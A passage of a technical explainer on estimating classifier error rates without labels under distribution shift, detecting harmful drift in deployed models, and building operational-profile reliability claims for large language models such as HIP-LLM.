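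In the bus stop example, the classifier reported a pedestrian in 19.6% of images after the stop opened, and its error rate under label shift was 3.6%. The developers could instead have assumed that each of the classifier's two outputs is wrong as often as before, which is covariate shift with the classifier's output as the only input. In the test set, 29.7% of reported pedestrians were false alarms and 0.53% of the images without a report contained a pedestrian, so the error rate would be 0.196 × 29.7% + 0.804 × 0.53% = 6.2%.

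Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrate the same problem with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because subscribers listen less, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros. They simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that accounts for missed cases and false alarms. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

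| What happened | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault erased activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes that customers with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old record's label, which is right if the fault changed the record but not the customer. When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate.

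### Average confidence

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the largest of these, q(x), is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, the classifier is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 90%. The estimated error rate on N operational inputs is then

λ̂ = (1/N) · Σ (1 − q(x_j))

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers first calibrate them on labelled data from the test profile. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant so that average confidence matches accuracy on the labelled data.

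Suppose the camera's classifier has a calibrated confidence of 99.9% on day images and 95% on night images. At the customer's site, where 40% of images show night, the estimated error rate is 2.06%, which is correct as long as the calibration still holds there. On unlit roads, the classifier might get 15% of night images wrong while its confidence stayed at 95%. The estimate would still be 2.06%, but the true error rate would be 6.06%. Concept shift can cause the same failure. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a model may remain confident in predictions that are no longer correct.

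A variant called difference of confidences estimates the operational error rate by adding the drop in average confidence from labelled data to operational inputs to the error rate on the labelled data. This cancels overconfidence that is the same in both settings, but not overconfidence that grows with the shift.

Calibrating all classes together can also hide opposite errors in different classes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that models trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately, so it can also estimate measures such as the share of pedestrians that the classifier detects. That share matters more than accuracy for the camera, since a classifier that never reported a pedestrian would be right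 on 95% of the original test images. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

### Comparing predictions with known class shares

Average confidence tends to be too optimistic under distribution shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it compares the model's probabilities with the labels the model itself chose, which are the labels that fit those probabilities best. The paper's method instead assigns labels in the same proportions as in the training data. Each assigned label is scored as one minus the probability the model gave it, and the estimated error rate is the lowest average score that any such assignment can achieve.

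For example, suppose half the training echoes contained a target. On ten new echoes, the detector reports one target and nine without a target, each with 99% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 1%. The new method has to label five echoes as targets to match the training data, so it contradicts four of the detector's answers, and its estimated error rate is (4 × 0.99 + 6 × 0.01)/10 ≈ 40%. This is reasonable if half the new echoes contain targets, but if targets have become rare, the detector may be right about all ten. The method therefore needs labelled data to supply the class shares, and those shares must stay the same in the new data.

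Zang and colleagues tested the method on sea radar recorded over three days in China, with real buoys and ships and one simulated type of target. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and applied each to 70 other recordings. To stop easy recordings from dominating the results, they averaged the estimation errors within ranges of the true error rate and gave each range equal weight. With two classes, average confidence was off by 32 percentage points and the new method by 3.8, or 2.2 with a threshold that limits the effect of unusual outputs. With five classes, the corresponding errors were 38, 9.5 and 6.2 points. The confidence-based estimates were worst when the detector was least accurate, which is when a warning matters most. Zang and colleagues assumed that class shares changed little between recordings, so these results do not show how accurate the method would be under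 label shift.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method that counts inputs with low confidence instead of averaging confidence. On labelled test data, developers find the threshold t at which the share of inputs with a score s(x) below t equals the measured error rate. The score can be the confidence or another measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. The estimate is the share of operational inputs below the same threshold:

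λ̂ = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(x_j) < t]

The camera's classifier made 59 errors on 10,000 test images. The method sets a confidence threshold that 59 of those images fall below, say 70%. If 240 of 10,000 images from the new site fall below 70%, the estimated error rate there is 2.4%. The method assumes only that the number of images below the threshold still equals the number of errors after the shift, even if they are not the same images. It fails if the new site adds many errors made with high confidence.

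Garg and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in a simplified model where a classifier uses one reliable feature and one misleading one. The estimate stays correct no matter how often the misleading feature points to the wrong class. But the method overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature varies over a narrower range in operation than in testing.

In their experiments, the average error in estimated accuracy was below five percentage points on most shifts caused by image corruption or by collecting new data. When the classes contained kinds of object that were missing from training, the error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, even after temperature scaling. Using average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 22 to 30 points. For the roadside camera, a comparable change would be the arrival of electric scooters.

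### Agreement between models

Developers can also train the same network twice with different random seeds and count how often the two versions disagree on operational inputs. In the simplest method, the disagreement rate is the estimated error rate. With two classes, the disagreement rate is

D = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and s is the share of inputs that both models get wrong. If each model is wrong on 2% of images and half of those errors are shared, D is 2% and the estimate is exact. If each is wrong on 6% of images at a new site and they share errors on 5%, D is still 2%. Models with the same architecture and training data are likely to share errors, so the method can badly underestimate the error rate.

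Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more reliable way to use agreement. Researchers already knew that on many benchmarks, a network's accuracy on shifted data is a nearly linear function of its accuracy on ordinary test data, after a transformation Φ⁻¹ that converts each percentage to a position on the normal curve:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in operation) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in testing) + b

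Fitting this line directly requires operational labels. Baek and colleagues observed that agreement rates between pairs of networks lie on almost the same line. Developers can therefore estimate a and b from unlabelled data and apply them to a model's measured test accuracy.

On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of images collected to match CIFAR-10, the agreement rates give a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 95% test accuracy, the formula predicts 88.6% on the new images. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

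The method needs labelled test data and at least three networks, although saved copies from different stages of one training run also worked fairly well. Developers can partly check the method by seeing whether the agreement rates form a line. On the eight datasets where they did, the average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. On tissue images from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras, neither agreement nor accuracy formed a line, and the errors were 5.5 and 5.0 points.

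The relation between the two lines has been observed, but there is no proof that it will hold for the next shift. In the example with the dark shapes, the agreement rates are the same whether the shapes are bollards or people, so the check gives the same result in either case.

### Recalibrating to the new inputs

A classifier can lose its calibration under covariate shift even if its error rate on each kind of image stays the same. Suppose half the test images it classifies with 90% confidence show lit streets, where it is right 98% of the time, and half show unlit streets, where it is right 82% of the time. It is right on 90% of these images overall, so its confidence is calibrated on average. If 80% of the images it classifies with 90% confidence in operation show unlit streets, it is right on only 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2% of them.

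Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct this with a method called PAPE, for binary classifiers on tabular data. It first estimates importance weights, then uses them to recalibrate the model on labelled reference data. For a given confidence q, the recalibrated probability of a correct answer is

c(q) = Σ w_j · 1[answer j is correct] / Σ w_j

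where the sums are over labelled inputs with confidence close to q. In the example, lit images have a weight of 0.4 and unlit ones 1.6, which gives 85.2%. The estimated error rate is the average of 1 − c(q) over the operational inputs.

The same probabilities give the expected numbers of correct reports and false alarms. If a reported pedestrian has a recalibrated probability of 85.2%, it adds 0.852 to the expected number of correct reports and 0.148 to that of false alarms. Developers can therefore estimate any measure that depends on these counts.

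PAPE accounts for changes in the mix of inputs that ordinary calibration would miss. But it works only under covariate shift, with accurate weights and labelled examples of every kind of input that occurs in operation. If the classifier's accuracy on unlit streets falls from 82% to 70%, the recalibrated estimate stays at 85.2%.

### How large the errors are

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the widest recent comparison of accuracy estimation methods for image classifiers. Their own method, FRAP, mixes the classifier's probabilities with those of a general-purpose image model, either CLIP or SigLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then measures how well the classifier's answers match the mixture, and uses a threshold set on labelled data to convert the scores into an error rate.

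The methods were tested on 18 shifts, with different random seeds and stages of training and, for most datasets, two network designs. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, over all shifts and for the worst shift.

| Method | Average error | Worst shift | Data in the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | Handwritten digits |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 | 13.8 | Handwritten digits |
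| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.3 | 17.9 | CIFAR-100 |
| Optimal transport | 7.7 | 13.9 | Animal photographs |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 19.5 | CIFAR-100 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 22.1 | Animal photographs |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 22.4 | Animal photographs |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 13.8 | 23.6 | Animal photographs |
| Disagreement between two models | 14.9 | 31.3 | ImageNet, 200 classes |

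Each worst-shift figure is an average over many trained models, so the error for a single model can be larger. The ranking of methods also changes between datasets. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by only 2.0 points, while FRAP with CLIP was off by 12.4. Optimal transport was much more accurate than thresholded confidence on the sea radar, but only slightly more accurate on the digits.

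FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points when Li and colleagues replaced the general-purpose model's output with random probabilities. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold, so FRAP may still fail when the classifier assigns high confidence to wrong predictions.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, that the best method depends heavily on the case. In their synthetic tests of binary classifiers under covariate shift, average confidence often beat more complex estimators.

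*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned several copies of the same pretrained model and found that they often agreed too much on shifted data for their agreement to give a good estimate of accuracy. Starting each copy with a different random final layer solved much of the problem. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this gave an estimation error of 15% relative to the true accuracy, compared with 37% when the copies differed only in the order of their training data.

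With varied sets of models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 for language tasks, the simpler agreement-line method had relative errors of 0.4% to 14%. Thresholded confidence had errors of 2.6% to 84%, the largest on product photographs. These ranges exclude shifts on which the agreement rates did not form a clear line. The agreement-line method was also unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

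### Why an estimate is not a bound

A safety claim needs a confidence bound on λ that holds for every operational distribution the assumptions allow. Unlabelled data alone can give only a lower limit on λ. If two models disagree on 10% of inputs, at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more. If 20% of images contain a pedestrian and the classifier flags only 10%, its error rate is at least 10%. But both models could be wrong on every input where they agree, so without an assumption about labels the only safe upper limit is 100%.

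Some methods provide intervals under a suitable assumption. Ulichney and Coston give one for covariate shift that is valid in large samples, and confidence intervals for the confusion matrix do the same for label shift. Kivimäki and colleagues derive intervals for average confidence, but these require calibrated probabilities.

The estimated error rate can be far too low if that requirement isn't met. Suppose the camera's classifier processes 6,000 day images and 4,000 night images, with the same calibrated confidences as before. The expected number of errors is 206, with a standard deviation of 14 if errors are independent, so a 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.8% to 2.3%. On unlit roads, the classifier gets 15% of night images wrong at the same confidence. The interval would therefore be the same, but the true error rate would be 6.06%.

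Conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, provided that the new inputs are exchangeable with the labelled ones or meet some weaker condition. Li and colleagues note in their work on MOVAL that this guarantee does not directly measure the model's performance. For example, a set with both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" always contains the correct label, even if the classifier gets every input wrong.

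A small average error on benchmarks does not give a bound either, because a bound has to cover nearly all shifts, not just typical ones. An assessor could try adding the largest benchmark error to the estimate as a safety margin. If the new site were a random draw from the same population as the 18 shifts, there would be only a 1 in 19 chance that its error exceeded all of theirs. FRAP's largest average error is 12.4 points, so an estimate of 2.06% would become a bound of about 14.5% at roughly 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the assessor would need 99 such shifts.

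Even this margin is hard to justify. Researchers chose the benchmark shifts for convenience, and several of them use the same collection of photographs. We have no reason to treat the shift on a customer's road as a random draw from the same population. The margin is also far too large for most safety claims, since an error of one percentage point is ten times a target of 10^-3.

A few hundred labelled images chosen at random from operation are better than label-free estimates, because they give a valid confidence bound without any assumption about how the labels have changed. Label-free estimates can still help developers decide which sites to sample first.

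## Detecting drift in a deployed model

An accuracy estimate describes the inputs it was measured on, but a deployed system keeps receiving new ones. Operators monitor for drift so that they can stop relying on a reliability claim that no longer holds. They can check whether the inputs have changed, or whether the failure probability λ has risen above the claimed bound. The claim depends only on λ, but input changes are much easier to observe.

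### Changed inputs and a changed failure probability

Inputs can change without causing more failures. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and applied it to photographs from the other side. Statistical tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a harmless shift in the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further right than those in the test set.

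The failure rate can also rise while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose 1% of the roadside camera's images show someone on an electric scooter and no pedestrian, and the classifier correctly reports no pedestrian in each of them. If the road authority then decides that scooter riders count as pedestrians, the error rate rises from 0.59% to 1.59%, about twice the developers' 0.8% bound. A monitor that checks only the images cannot detect this change.

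### Comparing two batches

The oldest detectors are two-sample tests, which compare recent inputs with a reference batch. Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a few numbers, such as a compressed code or the classifier's probability for each class. They compared the two batches one number at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To keep the false-alarm rate within 5% with K numbers per image, they raised an alarm if any of the K tests was significant at 5%/K. They also trained a second classifier to tell the batches apart. The table shows how often each method detected simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

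| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Codes from a trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| The classifier's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Batches, using a second classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities, which every deployed classifier already produces, worked best for detecting shift. But even with 10,000 images, they revealed only 54% of the small shifts.

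To judge whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues labelled the images that the second classifier most confidently identified as new, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. This needs few labels, but it measures accuracy on the most unusual images rather than on a typical sample.

### Testing continuously

If operators run a drift test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day on a fresh batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Sequential tests instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often operators check.

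*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a likelihood ratio for events that either happen or do not. A simple version is

M_t = Π (r/p₀)^(Y_s) · ((1−r)/(1−p₀))^(1−Y_s)

where the product runs over observations s = 1 to t. Y_s is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, p₀ is the highest acceptable probability of the event, and r is the higher probability that the test looks for. M starts at 1 and behaves like a gambler's stake. As long as the event's probability, given everything seen so far, is at most p₀, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that M reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

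For the roadside camera, the event is a night image, with p₀ = 10% and r = 40%. Each night image multiplies M by 4 and each day image multiplies it by 2/3, which are the importance weights for this shift. With α = 1%, the alarm goes off when M reaches 100. Once 40% of images show night, ln M rises by an average of 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.6 · ln(2/3) = 0.31 per image, so it takes between 15 and 20 images on average to reach ln 100 = 4.6.

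This alarm shows only that night images have become more common. To test the claim itself, the operators can use the error rates of 0.1% by day and 5% by night. The overall error rate exceeds 0.8% when night images make up more than 14.3% of the total, so they set p₀ to 14.3%. If they don't trust the old error rates, they have to label images and count errors, with p₀ = 0.8% and r = 2.06%.

| What the operators test | Labels needed | Average delay if the change comes at the start | Highest average delay with restarts |
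|---|---|---|---|
| Night share above 10% | No | 15 to 20 images | 36 images |
| Night share above 14.3% | No | 23 to 29 images | 55 images |
| Error rate above 0.8% | Yes | 660 to 800 images | 1,560 images |

The last column is for changes that come later. While only 10% of images show night, M shrinks. After 1,000 such images, M is so small that it would take about 730 more images after a change to bring it back to 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by starting a new test at every observation and adding up their values of M. Its guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually happen, but it sets a minimum for the average time until the first one, which is 20,000 images in the table.

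All these delays apply when operators draw images at random from whole days. If the monitor instead processed images in the order they arrived, four night images in a row would multiply M by 256 and set off the alarm on the first evening.

### Auditing labelled inputs

A simple alternative is to label 1,000 random images and count the errors. The operators would expect about 6 errors before the change and 21 after it. If they raise an alarm at 16 or more errors, a classifier exactly at the 0.8% bound triggers the alarm less than 1% of the time, and the audit detects the change with 87% probability.

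After 1,000 labels, the sequential test raises an alarm only if there are at least 19 errors, because it also has to account for possible false alarms at every earlier look. But it usually detects the change before all 1,000 labels are in, and operators can continue the test if it hasn't. Both methods are far slower than counting night images, but they can also detect when night images become harder or the labelling rule changes.

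Smaller rises take much longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) notes that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the average loss. For the camera, detecting a rise to 1.0% takes about 20,000 labelled images, even if the operators set r to exactly 1.0%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a sequential test that does not require a choice of r. The test calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate in testing and a lower confidence limit, valid at all times, on the error rate in operation. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any kind of shift, provided the inputs are independent.

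One experiment used distorted handwritten digits and allowed the error rate to rise by ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although people see it as the mildest of the distortions. A ten-point tolerance is far too wide for the camera, because the claim about it allows a rise of only 0.21 points.

When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, and this average can hide a recent rise. If the camera has processed 10,000 images at an error rate of 0.59% and the rate then jumps to 2.06%, the average takes about 1,670 more images to exceed 0.8%. Operators can restart the average regularly, but each restart discards evidence.

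Prediction-powered inference, which corrects many machine labels with a few true ones, can shorten the delay before an alarm. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor never raised one. They allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

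The labelled inputs must be a random sample. Ulichney and Coston warn that a shift can look harmless among labelled cases while the model gets much worse for groups whose outcomes nobody recorded.

### Looking for harm without labels

Several recent methods are designed to ignore harmless shifts without using new labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. It uses labelled data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones, then monitors the share of operational inputs whose predicted error is above that threshold.

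Their error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, false discoveries, which are flagged inputs where the first model's error is small, almost always made up less than a quarter of the inputs flagged in operation. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false discoveries are no more common in operation than in the labelled data. Snow could break this assumption for the camera if the error predictor flags snowy images that the classifier handles well.

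*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models to detect harmful shifts. D3M learns a distribution over the network's last layer and samples many alternative sets of predictions from it. For each batch of inputs, it finds the alternative that disagrees most with the deployed model. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than in 90% of batches of familiar data. The table shows D3M's power (the probability that it detects a harmful shift) with 10 or 50 inputs and a false-alarm limit of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during operation.

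| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 patients | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 images | Tissue images, 10 / 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on classifier outputs | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Two-sample test with a learned kernel | 9% / 27% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two-sample tests with 50 images did little better than random alarms. D3M did much better, but its results varied between runs. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation of its power was 33 percentage points.

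Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M cannot reliably detect some harmful shifts. If a shift does not raise the greatest disagreement among the alternative models, the power stays close to the false-alarm rate however many inputs the operators collect. The theory also assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, so it does not cover a change like the scooter rule.

### Delays and false alarms in recent tests

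Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a sequential test with a false-alarm limit of 1% to monitor how unusual each labelled error is compared with earlier ones. In three datasets where they changed the relation between inputs and labels, the average detection delays were 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach. The delays are probably shorter partly because *WATCH* tests for any change in the errors, which is easier to establish than a rise in their average.

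WATCH reweights the old data when the inputs change, so that a mild covariate shift does not set off its error monitor. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the error monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor does not, the likely cause is concept shift.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (October 2026) showed that standard tests of this type detect a shift more slowly the longer they have run without one. The power of the paper's own detector hardly depended on when the shift came. Nearly all the methods kept their false-alarm rate below the 5% limit, but one reached 10% on corrupted photographs.

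Counting only successful detections can make a monitor look better than it is. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested 800 combinations of classifier and shift, and its monitor eventually raised an alarm in every one. But in 106 of them, the monitor either raised the alarm before the shift or also raised one on a matching stream without a shift. Excluding these cases leaves a validated detection rate of 87%. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across classifiers.

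False alarms can be far more common when data arrive in their natural order than when they are shuffled. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on shuffled data gave rates of 68% to 99% on two real streams. The streams were already drifting, so the alarms did not show whether a simulated fault had occurred. Setting the thresholds on unshuffled data removed the false alarms but left almost no power to detect the fault. Operators therefore have to measure false alarms on their own data, in the order they arrive.

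### When the population and the data both change

Leest and colleagues (October 2026) estimate a model's performance by reproducing both population changes and data faults in old labelled data. On 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.048 when they assumed no change, 0.038 when they reproduced only the population change, 0.040 when they reproduced only the fault, and 0.026 when they reproduced both.

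They then replayed twelve weeks of customer records from the music-streaming service with five simulated faults added. In week 6, a failed database join affected many customers, but repairing it would have barely improved the model's performance. A less obvious fault in the payment data did more harm. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show it. The simulated faults had not caused this fall, which coincided with a near doubling of the share of customers who left. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so operators who relied on the estimate would have learned of the problem more than a month late.

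In April 2020, drift also led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off a sepsis alert made by Epic, a supplier of medical records software. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the model was raising spurious alerts because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

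By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, and found almost no decline in performance on later records. When they trained it only on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, its performance fell clearly, and every detector they tried raised an alarm. These tests used past records, so they do not show how quickly a hospital would have responded.

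### What an alarm does to a claim

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that recent detectors, including WATCH, D3M and the method by Amoukou and colleagues, do not include a procedure for responding to an alarm. Operators should therefore decide before deployment what each kind of alarm means for the reliability claim.

The safest response is to suspend the claim immediately and investigate afterwards. The system can sometimes keep running, but any safety argument that relied on the camera's 0.8% bound can no longer use it. The bound may also have been wrong for some time. If the camera takes 10,000 images a day and the operators label 50 of them, the sequential error test needs about two weeks to detect the change. By then the classifier has made roughly 2,000 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

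If a change in the share of night images triggered the alarm, the operators may be able to replace the claim. Their old test results support a bound of about 3% for 40% night use if the error rates for day and night images have not changed. They can also restrict the camera to daytime, where the same results support a bound of about 0.22%. Neither option is safe if the labelled audit shows more errors within each class.

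Retesting restores the original claim only if the alarm was false or the shift was harmless. If the operators label 10,000 random images from the new mix, they should expect about 206 errors and a 99% bound of about 2.4%. To meet a requirement of 0.8%, they would need a better model. They should also use new images for the retest, because the images that set off the alarm are likely to contain more errors than usual by chance.

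The operators can also give the old record partial credit, based on the no-worse-than belief φ. After an input alarm, a high φ may still be defensible, for example if night images have become rarer. But if labelled errors set off the alarm, the operators have direct evidence that conditions are worse, and giving the old record any credit would be hard to justify.

### What silence supports

How much a quiet detector supports a claim depends on its power. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a harmful shift has occurred, and a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate stays quiet. If its power is 74%, as for D3M with 50 CIFAR-10.1 images, the probability of a harmful shift falls to

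0.1 × 0.26 / (0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.1%

If its power is 12%, as for the two-sample test on classifier outputs, the probability falls only to 9.8%, so the assessor learns almost nothing.

These power figures come from particular benchmark shifts, and nobody knows the power against the shift that will occur on the customer's road. An assessor who must allow for every kind of shift, including a new labelling rule, therefore cannot treat the absence of an alarm from a label-free detector as evidence for the reliability claim.

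The power of a labelled audit is easier to calculate, because it depends only on the error rate and the number of random labels. The audit of 1,000 images detects a rise to 2.06% with 87% probability, but a rise to 1.0% with only about 5%. Operators should therefore report the upper confidence bound from each audit, not just whether it raised an alarm. If the audit finds the expected 6 errors, it raises no alarm, but the 99% bound is about 1.5%, which is too high to confirm the claim of 0.8%. Pooling ten such audits would confirm it, but if they are monthly, the oldest results are nine months old, and pooling assumes that the error rate has not changed since then.

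## Reliability claims for large language models

The roadside camera has one task, so its operational profile only has to describe images. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers almost any written request, whether to draft a letter or debug a program. Nobody can list all possible requests, but developers can sort them by task type, language and kind of user, and estimate each class's share from usage records.

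### What usage records count

The largest published records come from OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline to classify messages by topic. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, they sampled 1.58 million messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of them, writing 28.1%, information-seeking 21.3% and computer programming only 4.2%.

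Anthropic makes such counts with a system called Clio, which has a model summarise conversations with Claude, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts only groups with enough different users. Coding made up 36% of Anthropic's sample in September 2025, according to a report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI just released its biggest study on ChatGPT's users*. A profile estimated from one company's users can therefore be badly wrong for another's.

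Both sources leave out some uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. An earlier version of the OpenAI methodology also excluded users under 18, deleted content and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. Clio's privacy threshold hides rare uses, which may be where a model fails most.

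The shares also depend on the unit counted. Chatterji and colleagues picked one message from each sampled conversation, while OpenAI's later data come from sampling all messages equally, so a coding session with 40 messages counts 40 times as much as a single question. Neither method gives the share of tasks. Language shares have a similar problem, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user the language they write in most often, which leaves out a bilingual user's second language.

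With over a million messages, random sampling error is negligible, but classification errors may not be. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, notes that the study checked its classifiers on only 149 conversations. The people who labelled those conversations by topic had an agreement score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Two users of the same model

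The operational shares p_i are estimated from usage records, but the failure probabilities λ_i have to come from tests. In this invented example, a manager and a developer use the same model for three kinds of task.

| Task | Failure probability | Manager's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2% | 70% | 10% |
| Factual questions | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Coding | 30% | 5% | 70% |
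| Overall failure probability | | 5.4% | 23.2% |
| Chance of ten tasks without failure | | 57% | 7% |

If the two users submit equally many tasks, the pooled failure probability is 14.3%, which is wrong for both. Using it to calculate the success rate for ten-task runs gives 21%, but the average of the two users' rates, 57% and 7%, is 32%. The 21% is calculated as if each task came from a randomly chosen user, but all ten tasks in a run come from the same user.

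### A hierarchy of tasks with a set of priors

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that combines test results with an explicit operational profile. HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It treats domains as independent, but uses results from each subdomain when estimating reliability in the others in the same domain.

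Suppose the model completes C_ij of N_ij test tasks in subdomain j of domain i. Its success probability there is θ_ij, which is one minus the failure probability. The prior for θ_ij is a Beta distribution with mean μ_i and strength ν_i, both shared across the domain. For given values of these two, the expected success probability after testing is

(C_ij + μ_i ν_i) / (N_ij + ν_i)

The estimate for a subdomain with few tests is therefore pulled towards the domain's average. This helps if the subdomains are similar, but can hide a weakness if they aren't. In the study, GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on another in the same domain. If the second benchmark had contained only 20 questions and GPT-4o had answered 11 correctly, the estimate with μ = 0.9 and ν = 50 would have been (11 + 45)/(20 + 50) = 80%.

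The assessor doesn't have to know μ_i and ν_i, because HIP-LLM gives each its own distribution, with two parameters that the assessor states as ranges. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express a belief that average reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9 by letting the first parameter of a Beta distribution for μ_i range from 8 to 18 and the second from 2 to 4. These ranges also allow means below the intended 0.8, since parameters of 8 and 4 give a mean of 0.67.

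The last step applies the profile. If W_i is the operational share of domain i and Ω_ij is the share of subdomain j within it, the overall success probability and the probability of completing n future tasks without failure are

p = Σ W_i · Σ Ω_ij θ_ij and R(n) = pⁿ

HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many priors and reports the lowest and highest results. Its experiments sample 160 parameter combinations per domain and at most 512 pairings between domains, so they can miss the extremes. The method also covers only priors of the chosen mathematical form, whereas conservative Bayesian inference finds the worst case over all priors compatible with the stated beliefs.

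### Results for four models

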